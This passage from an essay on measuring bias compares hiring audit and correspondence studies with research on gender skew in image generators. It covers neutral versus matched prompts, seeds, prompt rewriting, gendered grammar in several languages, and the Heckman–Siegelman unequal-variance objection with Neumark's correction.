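They then grouped similar prompts and averaged the shares. These are some of the most lopsided groups, with women's share averaged over the five generators:

| | Mostly women | Mostly men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, baseball grounds 7% |
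| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, musical instruments 27% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90% | Installers 0%, construction 1% |

Occupations were an extreme case. Most occupation prompts produced almost only men, while the share of women for object prompts clustered around 40 percent. Most studies use only occupations, so they exaggerate how lopsided generators are in general. Men were still more common overall, and usually appeared unless the prompt suggested something stereotypically feminine.

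Some patterns are hard to explain as copies of real life or even of common stereotypes. People tend to associate flutes and violins with women, and the generators drew more women with those than with drums or guitars. But overall, they drew mostly men with musical instruments.

For most of these prompts, we can't tell whether the generators exaggerate, because there are no official statistics on, for example, who bakes or owns a pillow. Girrbach and colleagues could make the comparison for 365 occupations. Depending on the generator, the images exaggerated the male majority in 79 to 88 percent of occupations where most real workers are men, but exaggerated the female majority in only 41 to 63 percent of those where most are women.

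A generator that exaggerated every majority would score high on both counts, while one that drew too many men everywhere would score high on the first and near zero on the second. These generators seem to do some of both. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a similar asymmetry for 75 professions. Image generators exaggerated men's share of stereotypically male jobs but came close to the real figures for stereotypically female ones. Dentists are an exception in the other direction, because three of the five generators that Girrbach and colleagues tested drew them mostly as women, although women are only about 40 percent of American dentists.

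Girrbach and colleagues' method discards pictures that show both a man and a woman, which probably makes the generators look more skewed than they are. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) describes tests of two commercial generators, GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4, on prompts about software engineers. In pictures of groups, GPT Image 2 showed no significant skew toward men, and Imagen 4's skew was much weaker than in its pictures of one person. A generator may draw a man when the picture shows one engineer and a mixed team when it shows six, and the method would count only the first picture.

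### "Someone" and "a human being"

A prompt can also leave out the job and the activity. Balestrio (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, used four phrases that most people would treat as interchangeable, each followed by "photorealistic". In January 2026, two commercial generators each made 400 pictures from each phrase, 3,200 in total, and software classified the perceived gender of the main figure. The table gives the share classified as men.

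| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All four | 70.6% | 6.3% |

About half of all people are women, so it hardly matters here whether the generators are compared with an equal split or a realistic one. Both are far from half, in opposite directions. Pooling the two gives 61.5 percent women, a fairly mild imbalance that describes neither generator. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew 396 women out of 400, so the old finding that image generators depict "a person" as a man clearly doesn't hold for it.

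The wording matters a great deal for GPT Image 1.5. Its overall figure of 70.6 percent men is an average over four phrases, and would be 85 percent without "someone". Girrbach and colleagues varied similar phrases and found only slight effects. They tested different generators, and their prompts also named an activity, a place, an object or a job, which probably reduced the effect of the opening words.

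Longer descriptions can also change the proportion of women and men in the images without mentioning gender. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write natural-sounding neutral prompts and a classifier to steer it towards wordings that produced more men or more women. In one case, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent.

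On Stable Diffusion 1.5, prompts from the search for men produced 91 percent men, while ordinary human-written occupation prompts produced 53 percent. Gupta and Brown tested the same generator with their own list of jobs and got 77 percent. The studies used different classifiers, but most of the disagreement presumably comes from the prompts. The share of men among the people a generator depicts means little unless the prompts are specified.

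### Four generations of one generator

A fixed list of prompts is more useful for comparing generators. Gupta and Brown chose 20 jobs, ten historically male and ten historically female, and wrote five neutral templates for each, such as "a photo of a" and "a headshot of a". They ran every prompt on the same 20 seeds in each of the four versions of Stable Diffusion, for a total of 8,000 pictures.

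Men appeared in 76.4 percent of the pictures. Even for the ten historically female jobs, 57.6 percent of the pictures showed men. Women appeared in 31 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of hair stylists, though 92 percent of American hair stylists are women.

| Version, oldest first | Men in the pictures | Average distance from equal shares | Average gap from women's share of the workforce |
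|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

Gupta and Brown conclude that bias worsened up to Stable Diffusion XL and then partly eased. The newest of the four versions clearly comes closest to the workforce's shares of women and men, but job by job, it is no closer to equal shares than the oldest.

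The two columns give different results because the newest version separates the jobs more by gender. It drew men in 45.2 percent of its pictures of the historically female jobs, down from 65.5 percent in Stable Diffusion XL, but 98 percent of its pilots were men, more than in any earlier version. Once a generator draws women in more than half of its pictures of preschool teachers, drawing more women moves it closer to the workforce and further from equal shares, so whether newer versions are fairer depends partly on which of those two standards is used.

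Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions respond more to the wording of the template. But each template has only 20 pictures per job, so much of that variation could be due to chance.

The newest of these versions dates from 2024, but strong defaults persist in later generators. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* ran neutral prompts for 67 occupations on Midjourney before building its balanced set of portraits. Men appeared in 73.9 percent of the 134 pictures, with a share of 82.1 percent when the prompt named the occupation and 65.7 percent when it described the work instead. With 67 pictures of each kind, that difference is only suggestive, but if it holds up, the job title itself accounts for part of the default.

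Unlike a headcount, that comparison doesn't require deciding how many of the people in a picture ought to be women, because the researchers varied the prompt. *EmergencyBias* (2026) takes a similar approach with seven recent generators, comparing emergencies with ordinary scenes in prompts that state no demographic attributes. The emergency settings increased the skews, most of all for gender.

### Asking for the default, and for its opposite

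The benchmark *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) goes further and puts a matched pair beside every neutral prompt. Dai, Liu and colleagues started from two collections of paired sentences that other researchers had written to test language models for stereotypes, and built their prompts and pictures in three steps.

1. A language model reduced each pair of sentences to a subject and two contrasting attributes, one stereotypical and one counter-stereotypical. For example, the subject might be a mover and the attributes "man" and "woman".
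2. The language model wrote three prompts for one scene. The neutral one might be "A mover helping with relocation", and the other two would ask for a man mover and a woman mover.
3. Qwen-Image, an open generator, drew each prompt on three seeds.

The neutral prompt shows what the generator does by default in that scene. The other two prompts differ only in the attribute, and each request either succeeds or fails, as when Zhang and colleagues asked for a dress on a woman and on a man. Dai and colleagues also know the default for the same scene, so they can check whether requests against it fail more often.

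A vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images, labeled each picture as showing one of the two attributes or neither. It wasn't told which attribute was the stereotype. Among the neutral pictures, 52.5 percent showed the stereotypical attribute, 5.4 percent showed the counter-stereotypical one, and 42 percent showed neither. A second judge labeled fewer pictures as showing either attribute, but the imbalance was similar, with 37.0 percent stereotypical and 3.5 percent counter-stereotypical.

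Dai and colleagues then sorted the scenes by how many of the three neutral pictures showed the stereotype.

| Neutral pictures showing the stereotype | Scenes | Stereotypical requests that succeeded | Counter-stereotypical requests that succeeded | Counter-stereotypical requests that produced the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 667 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| One or two | 398 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
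| All three | 765 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |

Where the default was strongest, the generator satisfied 97.3 percent of requests for the stereotype but only 53.5 percent of requests for its opposite. The two kinds of request succeeded about equally often where there was no default, which suggests that counter-stereotypical attributes aren't inherently harder to draw.

The 44-point gap is hard to interpret, however. If a generator already draws movers as men every time, requests for a man are almost certain to succeed nearly 100 percent of the time. The success rate for counter-stereotypical requests also rises as the default gets stronger, from 38.9 to 53.5 percent, probably because many scenes with no default involve attributes that are hard to show in a picture, such as being smart, so both kinds of request fail.

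The last column is better evidence that the default interferes with requests that go against it. With no default, requests for the counter-stereotype almost never produced the stereotype instead. With a strong default, 31 percent did. Among pictures in which the judge saw either attribute, the generator drew the requested counter-stereotype 93 percent of the time with no default and 63 percent with a strong one. The effect was larger on Stable Diffusion 3, where 47.6 percent of counter-stereotypical requests against a strong default produced the stereotype.

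These figures pool 11 kinds of stereotype, including race, religion and age. Gender accounts for 370 of the 1,831 scenes in the benchmark, but Dai and colleagues give no default rate for gender alone. They used a separate program that compares images to measure how much closer the neutral pictures were to the stereotypical version than to the counter-stereotypical one. The difference was 0.51 standard deviations for gender and 0.39 for all scenes, so the gender defaults were probably somewhat stronger than average.

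The gender scenes also don't all compare women with men. In one, the neutral prompt is "Gentlemen going around together", and the other two prompts make the gentlemen wealthy or homeless. The 97 and 54 percent therefore describe requests for and against stereotypes in general, and it would be a mistake to quote them as success rates for men and women.

### Scenes chosen because they showed a default

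It would also be a mistake to say that generators produce stereotypes in 52 percent of neutral prompts. Dai and colleagues began with 4,705 scenes and kept the 1,831 in which the neutral pictures leaned towards the stereotype. Two judges rated every picture from 0 (no stereotype) to 5 (extreme), and the researchers calculated:

lean = |neutral − counter-stereotypical| − |neutral − stereotypical|

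Suppose the stereotypical picture scores 5 and the counter-stereotypical one scores 1. If the neutral picture scores 4, the lean is 3 − 1 = 2, and if it scores 2, the lean is 1 − 3 = −2. A scene stayed in the benchmark if at least one judge's scores gave it a positive average lean over the three seeds.

A follow-up to Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment would make the same sort of selection as Dai and colleagues' benchmark if it sent new résumés only to the 111 advertisers that had favoured the White applicants. The gap in callbacks would almost certainly be much larger than the experiment's overall gap of 3.2 percentage points, but probably smaller than the gap those 111 had shown the first time, because some of them had favoured the White applicants by chance. The follow-up would show how severely those employers discriminate, and perhaps what makes them stop, but not how common such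 employers are.

Dai and colleagues found this shrinkage when they regenerated 300 of the kept scenes and 300 of the rejected ones with new seeds. On the original seeds, one of the judges had found a lean towards the stereotype in 86.6 percent of the kept scenes. On the new seeds, it found one in 61.2 percent of the kept scenes and 8.7 percent of the rejected ones. The selection did identify real defaults, but it also kept some scenes that had leaned towards the stereotype by chance.

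The retest also allows a rough estimate of the share of the original pool that leans towards the stereotype. The kept scenes are 39 percent of the pool and the rejected ones 61 percent, so the share is about 0.39 × 61.2 + 0.61 × 8.7, or 29 percent. The same calculation for Stable Diffusion 3, where 50.4 percent of kept and 17.5 percent of rejected scenes leaned that way, gives 30 percent. Even these estimates aren't the rates users would see, because every scene in the pool came from a sentence written to express a stereotype.

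Some of the neutral prompts were not entirely neutral, either. Dai and colleagues had a language model check 300 of them from the original pool, and it found no hint of either attribute in only 37 percent. For the rest, what looks like a default may partly be the generator's response to a hint in the scene. Plain prompts of the form "a photo of a mover" had no hint in 98 percent of cases, but they poorly predicted how the generator would draw the same subject in a scene.

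## Whether two prompts that differ in one word are comparable

Audit studies depend on the assumption that the two applicants differ in nothing relevant to the outcome except the protected attribute. Matched prompts need a similar assumption. "A woman riding a bike" and "a man riding a bike" differ in one word, but "woman" and "man" may differ in more than gender.

### What an audit has to hold equal

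Neumark writes the assumption as an equation. Suppose an employer offers each applicant a wage equal to their expected productivity, minus a penalty for members of one group. The researcher has made the applicants equal in schooling and experience. Then:

measured gap = discrimination + difference in everything else that affects productivity

The audit measures discrimination correctly only if the last term averages zero. Suppose employers offer women $1 an hour less than equally productive men. If the female testers seem less confident than the male testers, and employers value that difference at 50 cents an hour, the audit will show a gap of $1.50. If the female testers seem more confident, and employers value that difference at $1, the audit will show no gap.

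Live testers can easily violate the assumption, since they differ in manner and may know what the study is for. Giving them the same schooling and experience doesn't solve the problem and can make it worse, because the employer then has little else to compare, and a small difference in manner can decide who gets the job.

Written applications remove differences in manner, but an employer can still make assumptions based on sex, such as that women leave jobs sooner. Neumark doesn't treat this as a flaw in the measurement, because American rules forbid employers to make such assumptions about sex or race. A correspondence study measures the combined effect of dislike and these assumptions, and the law counts both as discrimination.

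### What names convey besides race

Written applications rely on names, which can signal more than the researcher intends. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, gives an example from New York birth records. About 92 percent of children named DaQuan, and about the same share of those named Jabari, have Black mothers. But only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers have any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris' mothers.

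Gaddis also asked 7,881 people which race they associated with various names. Names popular with highly educated Black mothers, such as Jalen and Nia, were less likely to be seen as Black than names popular with less educated Black mothers, such as DaShawn and Tanisha. Researchers who choose the names that signal race most clearly therefore tend to signal a less educated family too. Gaddis found 89 correspondence audits that used names to signal race, and in only 17.5 percent of them had the researchers tested how people perceived the names. In more than twice as many, they reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's study or another published list.

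Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, asked about class directly. In five surveys, 11,530 people judged 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents thought people with Black or Hispanic names had less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. In one survey that also stated the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names, although the gap was much smaller for Ivy League degrees.

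These results may still be compatible with those of Bertrand and Mullainathan, who found little sign that class explained the gap in callbacks. A résumé lists schools and jobs, so an employer has less need to guess someone's class from a name than a survey respondent who sees only the name.

Names that signal sex can also signal age, so a researcher who compares Brittany with Walter is probably comparing a woman in her thirties with a man in his seventies.

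### What else changes with the gender word

Unlike a person, a prompt has no manner or family background. But a generator learns words from captioned pictures, so the word "woman" may affect anything that pictures captioned "woman" tend to have in common.

Only some of these effects make the prompts incomparable. If the prompts say "woman" and "man" and the generator draws the women younger, the age difference is part of its response, much as an employer's guess about female applicants is part of the employer's response in a hiring audit. But if the prompts say "girl" and "man", the researcher has asked for the age difference. Researchers can judge a pair by what a person would take the two prompts to mean. By that test, "woman" and "man" are a good pair, leaving aside the dispute over whether sex can be varied alone even in principle. "Girl" and "boy" are a worse pair, because English speakers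 call adult women girls more often than they call adult men boys.

Rarity is another possible problem, since a generator has fewer examples of an unusual phrase to learn from. "Female surgeon" could be more common in captions than "male surgeon" even though most surgeons are men, because people tend to mention a person's sex when it's unexpected. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion stated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but only 30 percent of male ones. At those rates, more captions would mark a mechanic as female than as male if women made up more than about 31 percent of the mechanics pictured. Finding out whether the same is true of surgeons would require counting the captions.

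The gender word may also change the photographic style. Seshadri and colleagues quote a caption that begins "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic", which sounds like a posed stock photo. If many captions with "female" come from stock-photo agencies, a prompt with "female" may produce a posed picture too. Wu and colleagues found a hint of this in Stable Diffusion 2.0. Among the background elements that prompts hadn't mentioned, "backdrop" had a bias score of 0.15, which means the software detected backdrops between five and six times as often in the women's pictures as in the men's. A backdrop suggests a studio portrait. But this list included objects detected as few as five times in either set, so the exact ratio may be unreliable.

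Generators also have more pictures of men than of women to learn from. In LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned pictures from the web, about 42 percent of the people detected look like men and 35 percent like women, according to *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025). In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri describes a related finding about CLIP, which matches pictures with captions and supplies the text encoder for some versions of Stable Diffusion. CLIP tends to label white and male faces as "person" but other faces by race or gender. If "woman" adds more to "person" than "man" does, the prompt with "woman" is further from the neutral prompt. This is a good reason to run the neutral prompt as well, though it doesn't make the attribute gap wrong.

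Ordinary users seldom write matched prompts. Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, analysed more than 1.8 million prompts that people wrote for Stable Diffusion on the chat service Discord. The typical description of a woman was longer than that of a man. Users often called women "beautiful" or "pretty" and men "strong" or "rugged". Differences between the pictures people make of women and men therefore reflect both what users ask for and how the generator responds, and matched prompts measure only the generator's response.

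### Nouns, adjectives, pronouns and names

A researcher can state gender in several ways, and each may add something else.

| Marker | Example | What it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | a woman riding a bike | Adulthood, or youth if the noun is "girl" |
| Adjective | a female surgeon | A suggestion that the surgeon's sex is unusual; a stock-photo style |
| Pronoun | a surgeon washing her hands | Very little, but the generator may overlook it |
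| First name | Emily riding a bike | Age, class, ethnicity, nationality, or a particular person's face |

Nouns are the simplest choice for everyday scenes, and Zhang and colleagues used them throughout. They fit less well with job titles, so Wu and colleagues added "female" and "male" to their sentences about professions. A pronoun has the fewest associations but is also the weakest signal. If the generator ignores "her", the two prompts will produce similar pictures, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that gender makes no difference.

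Matched prompts that differ only in a first name would most resemble a correspondence study, but first names are probably the worst choice. AlgorithmWatch's *Image Generators Are Trying to Hide Their Biases* reports that when the nonprofit had generators draw politicians, some of the pictures included Turkish, Armenian or Thai flags, apparently based on the name alone.

A name may also produce a real person's face. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested four open generators on the names of 1,269 public figures from Wikipedia and on an altered version of each name, such as "Jolie Fuster" for Jodie Foster. When given a famous name, a generator often drew the real person, so its pictures resembled one another. Its pictures for unfamiliar names varied more and showed invented faces that fitted each name's apparent gender and ethnicity.

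With one of the generators, Stable Diffusion XL, a simple statistical test using only the generated faces could distinguish the real names from the altered ones 79 percent of the time, and 90 percent of the time among the more famous half of the names. If only one name in a matched pair belongs to a celebrity, the researcher is comparing a picture of a particular person with a guess based on the demographics the other name suggests. Most first names are too common to cause this problem, but some celebrities, such as Shakira, are known by one name.

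### What a shared seed holds fixed

Using the same seed for both prompts starts both images from the same noise, but the scenes can still differ because the prompt affects every round of noise removal.

Sometimes the two pictures are almost identical. *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) shows two portraits made from the same seed, one with the English word "doctor" and one with the German "Doktor". The portraits are nearly the same except for the doctor's apparent gender, so the effect of changing the word is easy to see.

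Most pairs match less closely. Wu and colleagues' triplets also shared a seed, but by one measure about 39 percent of the pixels differed noticeably between the neutral and feminine pictures, and about 36 percent between the neutral and masculine ones. In one example, changing the gender word also changed the musical instrument. Pictures with the same seed may therefore have different objects, backgrounds and layouts. This makes a shared seed a much weaker control than a shared résumé, which gives two applicants the same qualifications.

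Some commercial services don't let users set the seed. Gupta and Brown, for instance, report fixed seeds for their four versions of Stable Diffusion but not for GPT Image-1, which they used through OpenAI's online service. A comparison without shared seeds is still fair if each prompt has enough pictures, because neither prompt gets better noise on average. But the researcher can't pair the pictures, which makes the comparison somewhat less statistically precise. Researchers also can't regenerate the same pictures later to check the result, or show that a particular picture of a woman in a dress would have had a suit if the prompt had said "man".

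### When the service rewrites the prompt

In many commercial services, a language model rewrites the user's prompt, usually making it longer, before sending it to the image generator. In a 2024 test described in Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation*, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 turned a request for a banana into a short paragraph about a ripe, glossy banana on a white background.

Prompt rewriting matters more when the picture shows a person. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, found that DALL-E 3 had expanded "A Doctor" into a description of a South Asian woman with her hair in a bun and an expression of "gentle concern and genuine compassion". When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the service still rewrote it, this time as a description of a Middle Eastern man with "a glint of determination in his eyes". These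 examples show that a stereotype could enter the prompt before image generation begins, though two examples don't establish that DALL-E 3 usually makes women compassionate and men determined.

Hammad and Sowah also made 50 pictures of a surgeon with each of four generators. Women appeared in 82 percent of DALL-E 3's pictures, 2 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's, and none of those from Stable Cascade, another open generator. Hammad and Sowah suspect that DALL-E 3's prompt rewriting explains the difference. That seems likely, but they had no DALL-E 3 pictures made without rewriting for comparison.

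Even if the rewriter keeps the stated gender, it might make matched prompts less comparable. "A woman riding a bike" could become a woman in a floral dress on a sunny lane, while "a man riding a bike" stays almost the same. The image generator would then receive two prompts that differ in a dozen words. The attribute gap would still correctly measure the whole service, which is what customers use, but the dress would come from the rewriter rather than the image generator.

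In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They studied countries and cultures instead of gender, using 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", in 31 combinations of language and place. They collected the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. For Finland, the rewriters added snow, pine and birch even to prompts about advertising, politics and family life.

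The researchers then ran original prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, along with GPT Image 1.5's rewritten versions, on two open generators that don't rewrite prompts. Kangaroos were a distinctive feature of the Australian pictures only when the prompts had been rewritten. Some Indian stereotypes, such as the bindi, appeared with the original prompts too, so those came from the image generators.

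Urman and colleagues note that the same method would work for gender. If the attribute gap for dresses were 0.05 with the original prompts and 0.20 with the rewritten ones, both on the same open generator, rewriting would have added 0.15. This is only an estimate of the effect of rewriting in the commercial service, because that service's image generator might respond differently to the same prompts.

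The method also requires access to the rewritten prompts. OpenAI and Google supplied them to developers but not to ordinary users of their websites. Urman and colleagues had planned to include a system from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but dropped it after xAI withdrew access to its rewritten prompts.

Rewriting can change the language too. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every rewritten prompt in English, whatever language the user had written in. A researcher who sends them German prompts to study the effect of German grammar may instead be studying how a language model translates German.

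### Languages without a simple neutral form

Many English job titles, such as "doctor", don't state gender. German uses either "Doktor" or "Doktorin", and neither corresponds exactly to "doctor". "Doktorin" always means a woman, while "Doktor" can mean a man but is also the usual word for a doctor whose gender is unknown, a convention called the generic masculine. A researcher who compares the two German words is therefore comparing a woman with someone who may or may not be a man.

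Friedrich and colleagues tested several ways around this. They wrote prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages, and native speakers checked the translations. Five open generators made 100 pictures from each of 3,630 prompts, more than 1.8 million pictures in total. The occupation prompts took up to four forms:

- **Direct:** the ordinary job title, in the generic masculine where the language has one.
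- **Feminine:** the explicitly female title, such as "Doktorin".
- **Gender star:** a German spelling, such as "Doktor\*in", meant to include everyone.
- **Indirect:** a description of the work, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" for an accountant.

For each prompt, the researchers measured how far the share of women or men was from one half, then averaged these distances. A prompt scores 0.4 whether it produces 90 men and 10 women or the reverse. Direct prompts gave strongly skewed results on all five generators.

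Grammar didn't explain the pattern well. Generators were also skewed in English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese, which don't have gendered job titles like those in German. One generator, MultiFusion, was much more skewed in Spanish than in French, although the two languages mark gender in similar ways. Some of the best scores came from languages that a generator hadn't been trained to handle, but only because the pictures were close to random and often had little to do with the prompt.

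The study drew wider attention in October 2025, when the Technical University of Munich publicised it. In the announcement, Rinner (2025) wrote that neutral wording reduced the stereotypes only slightly. But Friedrich and colleagues reported in the study itself that indirect descriptions lowered the skew substantially on average, though a good deal of it remained. The effect also varied by language and generator.

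Switching from a direct to an indirect description, however, can change the framing of the picture as well as the grammar of the prompt. A direct prompt for a pilot usually produced a portrait, while an indirect one often produced a person at work with a prominent background. Getting 100 pictures with a visible face from MultiFusion typically took 109 attempts with direct prompts and 122 with indirect ones.

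The gender star has a different problem, because the supposedly neutral word was close to the feminine one. The text encoder, which breaks words into pieces before processing them, split "Jurist\*in" (lawyer) into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending, and "Juristin" (female lawyer) into the same stem and ending. The star seems to have had little effect. In Friedrich and colleagues' examples, adding the star sometimes turned a man into a woman but not usually the reverse.

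A fairly good way to match prompts in German is to use "Frau" (woman) and "Mann" (man) and make the job title agree with each. This changes more than one word, but gender is equally explicit in both prompts. A neutral prompt is harder to write, because even the German word for "person" is grammatically feminine.

*Beyond Content* (2025) tests 200 words whose grammatical gender conflicts with the stereotype, such as Italian "guardia" (guard), which is feminine even when the guard is a man. The researchers put these words into otherwise neutral prompts and compared gendered languages with languages that lack grammatical gender. If the feminine noun produces more female guards than the English word does, grammar is a likely cause.

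### Checks a study can run

The simplest check is to paraphrase the prompts. If the gap for ties is about the same with "a woman at a table", "a woman sitting at a table" and "a photo of a woman seated at a table", it probably doesn't depend on one odd phrase. Each wording needs many pictures, because results from small samples vary by chance. Gupta and Brown made 20 pictures for each of five wordings per job. Across the wordings, the share of men typically varied with a standard deviation of 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion. If a generator draws a job as a man 80 percent of the time, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 9 points between independent samples of 20 pictures.

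A study can also state gender in more than one way. Suppose the gap for ties is −0.18 with "woman" and "man", −0.17 with "female" and "male", and −0.19 with pronouns. Gender is then the most likely explanation, since all three pairs have it in common. If the gaps are −0.18, −0.02 and −0.30, the particular words matter a great deal, and the researcher should report the results separately instead of averaging them.

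A third check is a placebo pair, which differs in a word that shouldn't matter, such as "a woman riding a bike" and "a woman riding a bicycle". Any change of wording can alter a picture, even with the same seed, and the placebo measures how much pictures change when gender stays the same. If switching from "bike" to "bicycle" changes the share of helmets by 6 percentage points, an 8-point gap between women and men is weak evidence of a gender effect. A placebo is particularly useful for a score like GEP, which chance alone pushes above zero.

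Several placebos are safer than one, because a word that seems irrelevant may not be. "Bicycle" might be more common than "bike" in captions of old photographs. The altered names that Alper and colleagues used are the closest thing to a placebo in these studies. For the least famous tenth of their public figures, the test barely distinguished the real names from the altered ones, as it should if the generators recognized neither. But the faces generated for the altered names varied slightly more than those for names the researchers had put together at random, although neither set was meant to refer to anyone real.

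## When groups differ in variance: the Heckman–Siegelman objection

An audit can find a gap where no employer discriminates, or miss discrimination that exists, if one group of applicants varies more than the other in qualities the researcher doesn't control. This can happen even if the two groups are equal on average. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman showed this in a chapter of *Clear and Convincing Evidence* (Fix and Struyk, 1993), a book on audits. The problem affects audits that use written applications as well as those that use live testers.

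### How equal averages produce unequal callbacks

Neumark sets out the argument for race, though it applies to any two groups. An employer can judge part of an applicant's productivity from the résumé but can't see the rest, such as reliability or tact, which varies from person to person. The employer calls back anyone whose total productivity seems likely to pass some threshold.

Suppose hidden productivity averages zero in both groups, employers know this, and nobody is prejudiced. The groups differ only in standard deviation, which measures how far people typically fall from the average. It is 1 in the "uniform" group and 1.25 in the "varied" group. The researcher gives every applicant an equally good résumé.

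If that résumé is weak, an applicant needs unusually high hidden productivity to pass, and more people in the higher-variance group have it. If the résumé is strong, only people with unusually low hidden productivity fall short, and the higher-variance group has more of them too. Employers will therefore favour the higher-variance group when the résumés are weak and the lower-variance group when they are strong.

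If hidden productivity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the callback rates are:

majority callback rate = Φ[(βx − c) / σ₀]

minority callback rate = Φ[(βx + γ − c) / σ₁]

Here x is the strength of the résumé, β is how much employers value each unit of it, c is the threshold, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the two standard deviations. The term γ represents discrimination and is negative if employers mark the minority down. The function Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a share of people; for example, Φ(0) is 50 percent.

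Let β and c both equal 1 and let γ equal 0, so there is no discrimination.

| Résumé strength | Uniform group (standard deviation 1) | Varied group (standard deviation 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (weak) | Φ(−1) = 15.9% | Φ(−0.8) = 21.2% |
| 1 (at the threshold) | Φ(0) = 50% | Φ(0) = 50% |
| 2 (strong) | Φ(1) = 84.1% | Φ(0.8) = 78.8% |

A researcher who sent weak résumés would report discrimination against the uniform group, and one who sent strong résumés would report discrimination against the varied group, even though the employers follow the same rule in both studies.

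Unequal variance can also hide discrimination. Suppose employers mark down everyone in the varied group by 0.25. With weak résumés, that group's callback rate becomes Φ(−1.25/1.25), or 15.9 percent, the same as the uniform group's, so the study would find no discrimination.

In this account, employers who see the same résumé and cannot see the applicant's hidden qualities should all make the same decision. An employer who calls back anyone with at least a 20 percent chance of passing would call everyone in the varied group and nobody in the uniform group. To allow for callback rates between these extremes, Neumark supposes that employers make different guesses about each applicant, or that hidden qualities matter more at some firms than at others. Carlsson, Fumarco and Rooth (2013), in *Artifactual Evidence of Discrimination in Correspondence Studies?*, let the threshold itself differ between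 firms. They also note that the objection disappears if the employer's response rises in a straight line with productivity, as a wage offer might, because then only the averages matter.

### How much extra variance it takes

Heckman (1998), in *Detecting Discrimination*, applied the objection to in-person audits from three American cities. In Washington, the white tester alone got the job in 46 of 241 audits, and the Black tester alone in 14. Heckman thought the three audits showed only a slight preference for white applicants, and argued that even this might result from how qualified the researchers had made their testers.

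The formulas show how much extra variance that explanation needs. In Washington, white testers got the job in 35.7 percent of audits and Black testers in 22.4 percent, including audits in which both got it. If nobody discriminated and the averages were equal, the standard deviation of hidden productivity would have to be about twice as large for the white testers as for the Black testers, which seems like a large difference.

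A much smaller difference in spread could explain Bertrand and Mullainathan's gap. Their callback rates of 9.65 and 6.45 percent could arise without discrimination if the standard deviation of unobserved characteristics were only 17 percent larger for applicants with White names. Employers called back so few people that the rates depend on the far end of the distribution, where a small difference in spread has a large effect. A difference of that size would be hard to rule out because nobody can see these characteristics.

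But it is also hard to say which group varies more. Some early economic models assumed that hidden productivity was more variable among Black workers. In a study with few callbacks, that greater variability would favour Black applicants and make discrimination look smaller than it is.

### Neumark's remedy

Neumark solves this by sending résumés of different quality. In the formulas, β is divided by the standard deviation, so a better résumé raises the callback rate less for the more varied group. Comparing how strongly the two groups' callbacks respond to better résumés gives the ratio of the standard deviations.

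Take the example in which employers mark the varied group down by 0.25, and suppose the researcher sends both weak and strong résumés.

| | Weak résumés | Strong résumés | Rise on the Φ scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform group | 15.9%, or Φ(−1) | 84.1%, or Φ(1) | 2.0 |
| Varied group | 15.9%, or Φ(−1) | 72.6%, or Φ(0.6) | 1.6 |

The ratio of the two rises is 2.0/1.6, or 1.25, which is the ratio of the standard deviations. Multiplying the varied group's −1 by 1.25 gives −1.25, which is on the same scale as the uniform group's −1. The difference of −0.25 is the penalty, which did not show up when only weak résumés were compared.

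Neumark checked the method on simulated data with no discrimination and a standard deviation 1.5 times as large in one group. The usual analysis produced gaps of up to about 10 percentage points in either direction, depending on the strength of the résumés, while the corrected analysis produced no gap on average.

The remedy depends on the assumption that employers value a better résumé equally for both groups. This could easily be false. If white students attend better schools, for example, a year of schooling may add more to a white applicant's expected productivity. A researcher using the method would then mistake this difference for unequal variance.

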